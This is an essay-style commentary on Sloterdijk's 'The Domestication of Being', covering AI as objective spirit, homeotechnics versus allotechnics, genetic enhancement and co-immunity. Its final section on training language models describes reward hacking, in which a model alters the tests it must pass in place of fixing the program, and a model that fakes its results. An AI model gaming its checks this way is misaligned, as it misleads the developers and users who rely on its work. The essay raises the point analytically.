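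Sloterdijk continues the series with computers. Intelligence and creativity now seem to be losing their exclusively human character, and he counts this injury as part of the "subjective cost of enlightenment". Those who make the discovery or build the machine can be proud of it, but most others only learn that they are less special than they thought.

In Freud's examples, Copernicus and Darwin discovered how things had always been, whereas a chess computer is something new. We can still learn something about ourselves from it if it shows that playing chess well never required a soul. The injury would then be how Günther's correction feels to people who had been proud of their souls. But the mere appearance of thinking can hurt just as much. An artist who loses a contest to an image generator may be bitter whether or not the generator has any imagination, so the bitterness is no evidence that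 machines think.

Barros applies "Wounded by Machines" to the reception of ChatGPT. Teachers worried about cheating, programmers worried about their jobs, enthusiasts said the future had arrived, and experts said AI was a neutral tool like a hammer. He had heard much the same about the internet and the sequencing of human DNA. He fears that people who only receive such injuries will respond with resentment, blind faith in technology or indifference, and that all three will make it harder to live together. The worry is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than a study of how people reacted.

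### What Sloterdijk has said since, and what readers have added

In 2015, The WorldPost asked Sloterdijk about AI. He called it "a hybrid term" for something long familiar. People's intentions, he said, survive in the tools, works and institutions they make, and others can later take up those intentions. He added that Hegel had meant just this by objective spirit. The idea is the same as in "The Domestication of Being", though he didn't mention the essay.

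By this definition, a school or a good saw already contains artificial intelligence. The definition also fits the Easter program, but it leaves out what is surprising about more advanced programs. A chess program can beat its author with moves the author would never have found, so it must contain more than the author's intentions.

The interview appeared under a more dramatic headline, "Man And Machine Will Fuse Into One Being", which Progressive Geographies' *The World Post interview with Peter Sloterdijk* (2015) repeats. The interviewer, not Sloterdijk, talks about fusion, attributing the idea to him in the first question. Sloterdijk answers that humans may go on shaping themselves through mental training, chemicals and perhaps genetic changes, and doesn't mention computers. He also rejects the "singularity" of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to extend their minds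 into the computing cloud, because it could include only a tiny group of exceptional individuals. *Antropotehnika i umjetna inteligencija* (2023) ("Anthropotechnics and Artificial Intelligence") is a Croatian translation of what seems to be the same interview, so it shouldn't be read as a response to ChatGPT, despite its date.

In *Co-Immunism In The Age Of Pandemics And Climate Change*, an interview from the coronavirus pandemic, Gardels asks Sloterdijk why Heidegger thought cybernetics meant the end of Western metaphysics. Sloterdijk answers with the essay's passage on intelligent machines, almost word for word, again without naming the essay. Later he says that machines, with their programmed purpose, could neither produce nor capture anything original. He is explaining Heidegger's fears at that point, so it would be a mistake to quote this as his own view of AI.

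Dubouclez (2019), in *What is the Difference between a School and a Cloud?*, applies the essay to AI more directly. He grants that AI isn't central to Sloterdijk's philosophy, but he takes "there is artificial intelligence" from a list in the essay and treats it as a thesis. He adds that machines can now decide as we do and that "they also think somehow". Sloterdijk doesn't say this in the essay. Dubouclez may have got the idea from a shortened English version, in which intelligent machines "compel the recognition of 'spirit'", as if they had earned respect as minds. In the fuller translation on Aphelis, they compel us to recognise that thought has entered matter and remains there, which is also true of books.

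Dubouclez is more convincing about education. If knowledge is available to everyone online, learners might do without the authority of teachers, and he finds support for this hope in the essay's last pages. But people who use a search engine don't know how it selects and ranks the answers. Dubouclez concludes that private companies such as Google and Facebook are quietly taking over from public institutions. The essay's concept of information doesn't cover this private control. Thought may well remain in matter for others to find and develop, but the matter usually belongs to someone, and the owner of a disk can decide who may read or correct the program on it.

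## Can technology cooperate with what it works on?

Sloterdijk thinks people have long treated matter as duller and more passive than it is. In the last pages of "The Domestication of Being", he asks what technology would be like if they stopped. He begins with their own bodies, the material nearest to them.

### The operable human

Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that we are on a plane where there are only human beings. Heidegger answered in the *Letter on Humanism* that we are on a plane where there is principally Being. Sloterdijk replaces Being with technology. He argues that tools, and the shelter they gave, produced humans, so nothing alien happens to people when they expose themselves to further manipulation, and they do nothing perverse when they change themselves by technical means.

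Sloterdijk finds a Christian version of this idea in a 1966 essay by the Jesuit theologian Karl Rahner. Rahner held that Christianity had freed people from the compulsion of nature, and that a mature person should therefore be willing to shape himself. He wrote that such a person must want to be "the operable man", even though it is still unclear how far this should go and in what way.

In their introduction to a journal issue on anthropotechnics, Roney and Rossi contrast Sloterdijk with Habermas, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, who asked what genetic technology threatens, such as personal autonomy or human nature. Sloterdijk can answer the worry about human nature, because if humans were technical creatures from the start, a treatment can't be wrong just because it is artificial. But being artificial doesn't make a treatment right either, and Sloterdijk himself lists preparation for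 war among the techniques by which cultures have formed people.

Sloterdijk writes that genetic interventions could be justified only if someone could show that they intelligently continue the evolution that took place in the hothouse, for aims that deserve recognition. Researchers and the public would have to understand how the creature they want to alter came about. Taken literally, this condition is very strict. Repairing a single gene that causes a fatal disease might meet it. But biologists still disagree about why human babies are born so helpless, so nobody could now show that a change meant to make children calmer or cleverer does. He also doesn't say who decides which aims deserve recognition.

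He also thinks that whatever laboratories do to individuals will have almost no effect on the species compared with two changes already under way. Natural selection has nearly stopped acting on humans, and their genes are mixing worldwide. In a note, he cites the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, who expected that, outside medicine, people would use genetics mostly to prevent unwelcome mutations.

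The claim about selection is too strong, since people still differ in how many children they have, partly because of their genes. The point about numbers is sound, because a few thousand altered children would make little difference in a population of billions, but it wouldn't reassure those children. It is also hard to reconcile with the opening of the essay, where Sloterdijk ranks biotechnology with nuclear weapons as something that could take whole societies hostage.

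### Forcing things and following them

Sloterdijk worries more that people might treat the human body as a master treats a slave. He thinks most technology so far has treated its materials this way, and he calls such technology *allotechnics*, from the Greek for "other". It cuts deep into materials and uses them for ends that are foreign or indifferent to them. A sawmill, for instance, turns every trunk into the same planks, whichever way the grain runs.

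In *homeotechnics*, from the Greek for "similar", people can't aim to turn things into something wholly different from what they already are or can become by themselves. A carpenter, for example, gets a stronger board by splitting a log along the grain. Sloterdijk mentions Spinoza and the wisdom of old craftsmen as forerunners. Spinoza remarked that his right to do as he likes with a table doesn't include making it eat grass.

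The change to cooperative technology depends on information, which Sloterdijk treats as a third value between mind and matter. He argues that if matter carries information, technicians can work with the most it can do instead of the least. In his view, "raw materials" then cease to exist, because the rawness was always in the people who treated materials crudely.

His extreme case of allotechnics is the atomic bomb. American strategists used it directly on human beings in 1945, and ever since, he writes, people have had every reason to believe that the most advanced technologists have no inhibitions. He thinks they are right to be wary of "the Oppenheimers and Trumans of genetics". He adds in a note that nobody has ever used biological weapons on people in war, and wonders whether such perversions are starting to bring less advantage. But the Japanese army did use them, dropping plague-infected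 fleas on Chinese cities in 1940 and 1941.

Sloterdijk gives no comparable example of homeotechnics. He says only that it appeared under headings like ecology and complexity science, and he compares it to reading the scores of "embodied intelligences" and helping to stage them in new ways. Van Tuinen (2009) also relates the idea to complexity theory and cybernetics. An everyday example might be a grower who releases ladybirds to eat aphids instead of spraying poison. The grower still wants to sell tomatoes, but relies on the ladybirds' normal behaviour to protect them.

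### Why masters are supposed to lose

Sloterdijk expects cooperative technology to change the people who use it. People can smash a rock without understanding it, but to get a bacterium to make insulin, they have to learn how cells read DNA. He says genetic code won't cooperate with people who violate it, just as open markets don't respond to a lord's moods.

Sloterdijk says the same of dealings with other people. In a densely connected world, he argues, an innovation can spread only if countless others also benefit from it, so people who cooperate and enrich others find more connections than people who command. He thinks those who work this way for long enough become more refined, and domineering characters die out. Slavery was abolished in the nineteenth century, and he expects what remains of lordship to be abolished in the twenty-first or twenty-second. He predicts intense conflicts on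 the way. The remnants of feudalism may ally themselves with popular resentment, but he thinks the failure of such alliances is as predictable as their appearance.

The forecast rests on a revised version of Plato's doctrine that evil is only a lack of good. In an "ecology of intelligence", what is mostly bad eliminates itself, what is mostly good spreads, and what is mostly neutral keeps things going.

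Sloterdijk gives nearly as much space to his reservations. He says homeotechnics doesn't abolish evil, which now takes the form of wanting to put others at a disadvantage in a contest of knowledge. Entrepreneurs and generals have to become clever before their rivals do, and they usually become only as clever as enlightened self-interest requires. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who considered an economic arms race between the United States, Japan and Europe the most likely and most dangerous development of the new century. Rivals hide what they know, which adds to the suspicion that Hiroshima had already justified.

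Sloterdijk understands why people described the race to sequence the human genome as a cognitive war. At worst, he says, it was one more attempt by crude people to rule over crude matter. He argues that when capital and empires seize information, world events become a kind of divine judgement that hostile intelligences pass on themselves. He ends by quoting Moses, who told the Israelites to choose life, and asks, without answering, how anyone could repeat that choice now that the opposition between life and death is breaking down.

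Even so, he thinks all this only delays the outcome, because advanced technical cultures can't rely on suspicion and secrecy for long. He expected the habits behind the genome race to be discredited by their own failures. This is one of the few predictions of his that we can check. The company Celera Genomics planned to sell access to its sequence, while the publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online for free. Celera gave up selling subscriptions and released its sequence in 2005, largely because of this free alternative. Patents on human genes lasted until 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. Much of the change that Sloterdijk expected the density of information to bring about came instead from public funding and a court ruling.

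### Vagueness, domination and ownership

Ferreira de Barros and colleagues concede that the idea risks remaining "overly vague and unduly optimistic". They reply that technology, as Sloterdijk understands it, has no fixed essence and changes along with human beings, so a new kind is possible. They also find candidates in his 2023 book *Die Reue des Prometheus*, such as renewable energy, food made by microbes and tiny devices that turn people's gestures into electricity, though he doesn't call them homeotechnics there. These examples make the idea less vague but don't justify the optimism, because a gentler technology can be possible without prevailing over other kinds.

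The bomb is a harder problem for the definition than Sloterdijk notices. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases more neutrons, which split further nuclei. The designers only had to bring enough uranium together quickly enough, without forcing it to behave differently. In their treatment of the uranium, they did what Sloterdijk asks of homeotechnics. Francis Bacon had already written in 1620 that we conquer nature only by obeying it, without suggesting that we treat it gently.

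Sloterdijk could reply, surely rightly, that the people of Hiroshima count too, and that nobody cooperated with them. But then what matters is how a technology affects those it can harm, and engineers won't learn that by studying the material more closely.

Sloterdijk gives a similar case in a later collection of lectures, *Was geschah im 20. Jahrhundert?* (2016), where he argues that several empires, from Rome to the United States, depended on herds of cattle for labour, mobility, protein and leather. Herders work with what cattle do anyway, which is graze, breed and stay together, but the surplus still went into conquest.

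Ferreira de Barros and colleagues also report an objection from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who saw every technology as a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for both poison and medicine. He thought Sloterdijk missed this ambiguity and showed hubris in seeing "existential opportunities" in the ecological catastrophe. Slavoj Žižek, who was more pessimistic about human nature, wanted solutions to start from political organisation.

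Sloterdijk gives a date for the decline of mastery, with a margin of two centuries, but hardly explains how it would happen. In particular, he never says what makes the bad eliminate itself. Dense networks carry computer viruses as readily as useful programs, and their density lets someone who controls a junction that everybody needs give orders. No event could refute his forecast if whatever survives counts as good.

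He has even less to say about who owns the technology. If a company bred a wheat that takes its nitrogen from the air, farmers would save on fertiliser and the soil would recover, but the farmers would have to buy new seed from the company every year. They would benefit from the innovation, as Sloterdijk requires, but still depend on its owner. He does mention capital, but he also says that the conflict between master and servant is turning into a phantom, which may survive only because rebels need a master to rebel against. Farmers who depend on the company for their seed would probably disagree.

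In the P2P Foundation's *Peter Sloterdijk on Allotechnologies vs Homeotechnologies*, Michel Bauwens recalls that the social philosopher André Gorz considered the logic of capital and the logic of science separate, though allied. If Gorz was right, scientists can learn to treat matter better while owners go on treating people as before. Lemmens and Hui, in *Apocalypse, Now! Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler on the Anthropocene*, at least raise the question of property by asking whether Stiegler's "internation", a proposed community of nations, could be a step towards a "global commons" of knowledge and capabilities.

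### The Earth as a partner

Sloterdijk had worried about technology and nature long before he wrote the essay. In *Traços fundamentais do pensamento de Sloterdijk sobre a técnica/tecnologia*, Sylla calls his position in *Eurotaoismus* (1989) still rather technophobic, though Sloterdijk already asked there whether a gentler, "poetic" technology was possible. He later applied homeotechnics to the ecological crisis, and Sanne van der Hout discusses this application in the article *The Homeotechnological Turn* (2014).

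Sloterdijk says in the lectures that people used to treat nature as stage scenery that would absorb anything they did in front of it. Cheap fossil fuel then gave them a way of life in which freedom means speed, distance and waste. He compares this to Jules Verne's Phileas Fogg, who runs out of coal on the Atlantic and burns the wooden upper parts of his ship. Climate scientists now call for the opposite. In the extreme case, each person would manage a small allowance of emissions, and the Earth would become "the frugal star".

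Sloterdijk doesn't believe that rich societies will give up their luxuries. Pavanini (2016) explains in *Per un'etica co-immunologica* that he proposes instead to get more out of the planet by rebuilding technology on homeotechnical lines and imitating living things. Humans would produce together with the Earth instead of exploiting it, and the effect might be like having several Earths. Sloterdijk claims only that nobody can rule this out in advance, which is a reason to try it but not to delay cutting emissions. Pavanini is broadly sympathetic but finds both the method and its feasibility debatable.

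In another piece in the same volume, "Von der Domestikation des Menschen zur Zivilisierung der Kulturen" ("From the Domestication of the Human Being to the Civilising of Cultures"), Sloterdijk asks whether humanity can tame itself. The question follows from his idea of the hothouse. According to Pavanini, he thinks that cultures domesticated their own members but stayed wild towards each other, making life homely for insiders by shifting violence and other burdens onto outsiders. Now that human activity fills the planet, there is no outside left to shift them to.

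Sloterdijk therefore calls for a second-order domestication, in which diplomacy, trade and large alliances would tame the cultures themselves. He calls the goal "co-immunity", a form of protection that no longer comes at other people's expense. Roney and Rossi consider it an open question what this means beyond "an ill-defined, environmentally tinted cosmopolitanism".

Sloterdijk is much less hopeful here than at the end of the essay, and expects the first half of this century to resemble the last century in its excesses. He has reason to be less hopeful, because the first domestication took an immense time and happened without anyone wanting it. The second has to be deliberate and fairly quick, and only the cultures that still need taming can carry it out.

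### Is training a language model allotechnics?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good test of Sloterdijk's distinction, though he did not apply it to them. Training starts with a network of billions of adjustable, initially random numbers. The network predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each round of predictions a procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. Later, people or other programs score the model's answers to requests, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

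Much of the way language models are developed looks homeotechnical. A model picks up French grammar from patterns already present in the text, without anyone writing the rules into it. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they try it, and part of their work is drawing out abilities it has already acquired.

But people who wrote letters or novels didn't write them so that a program could guess their words. Their texts have become raw material for someone else's purpose. Scoring then imposes a purpose on the model from outside. Because training rewards high scores rather than actual help, a model can learn to game the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to repair a program until it passes certain tests might change the tests instead.

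Sloterdijk could take this as confirmation that forcing a complex material produces only the appearance of obedience. But one could equally say that the model cooperated perfectly, because it did what the scoring rewarded and the developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know what the material is like before anyone works on it. Wood has a grain before a carpenter cuts it, and the Earth had a climate before there were engineers. But an untrained network has hardly any tendencies for a developer to respect, and what it "can become" includes both an honest assistant and one that fakes its results. Homeotechnics gives developers no reason to prefer the honest one, so they have to find that reason in their duties to the people who will rely on the model.
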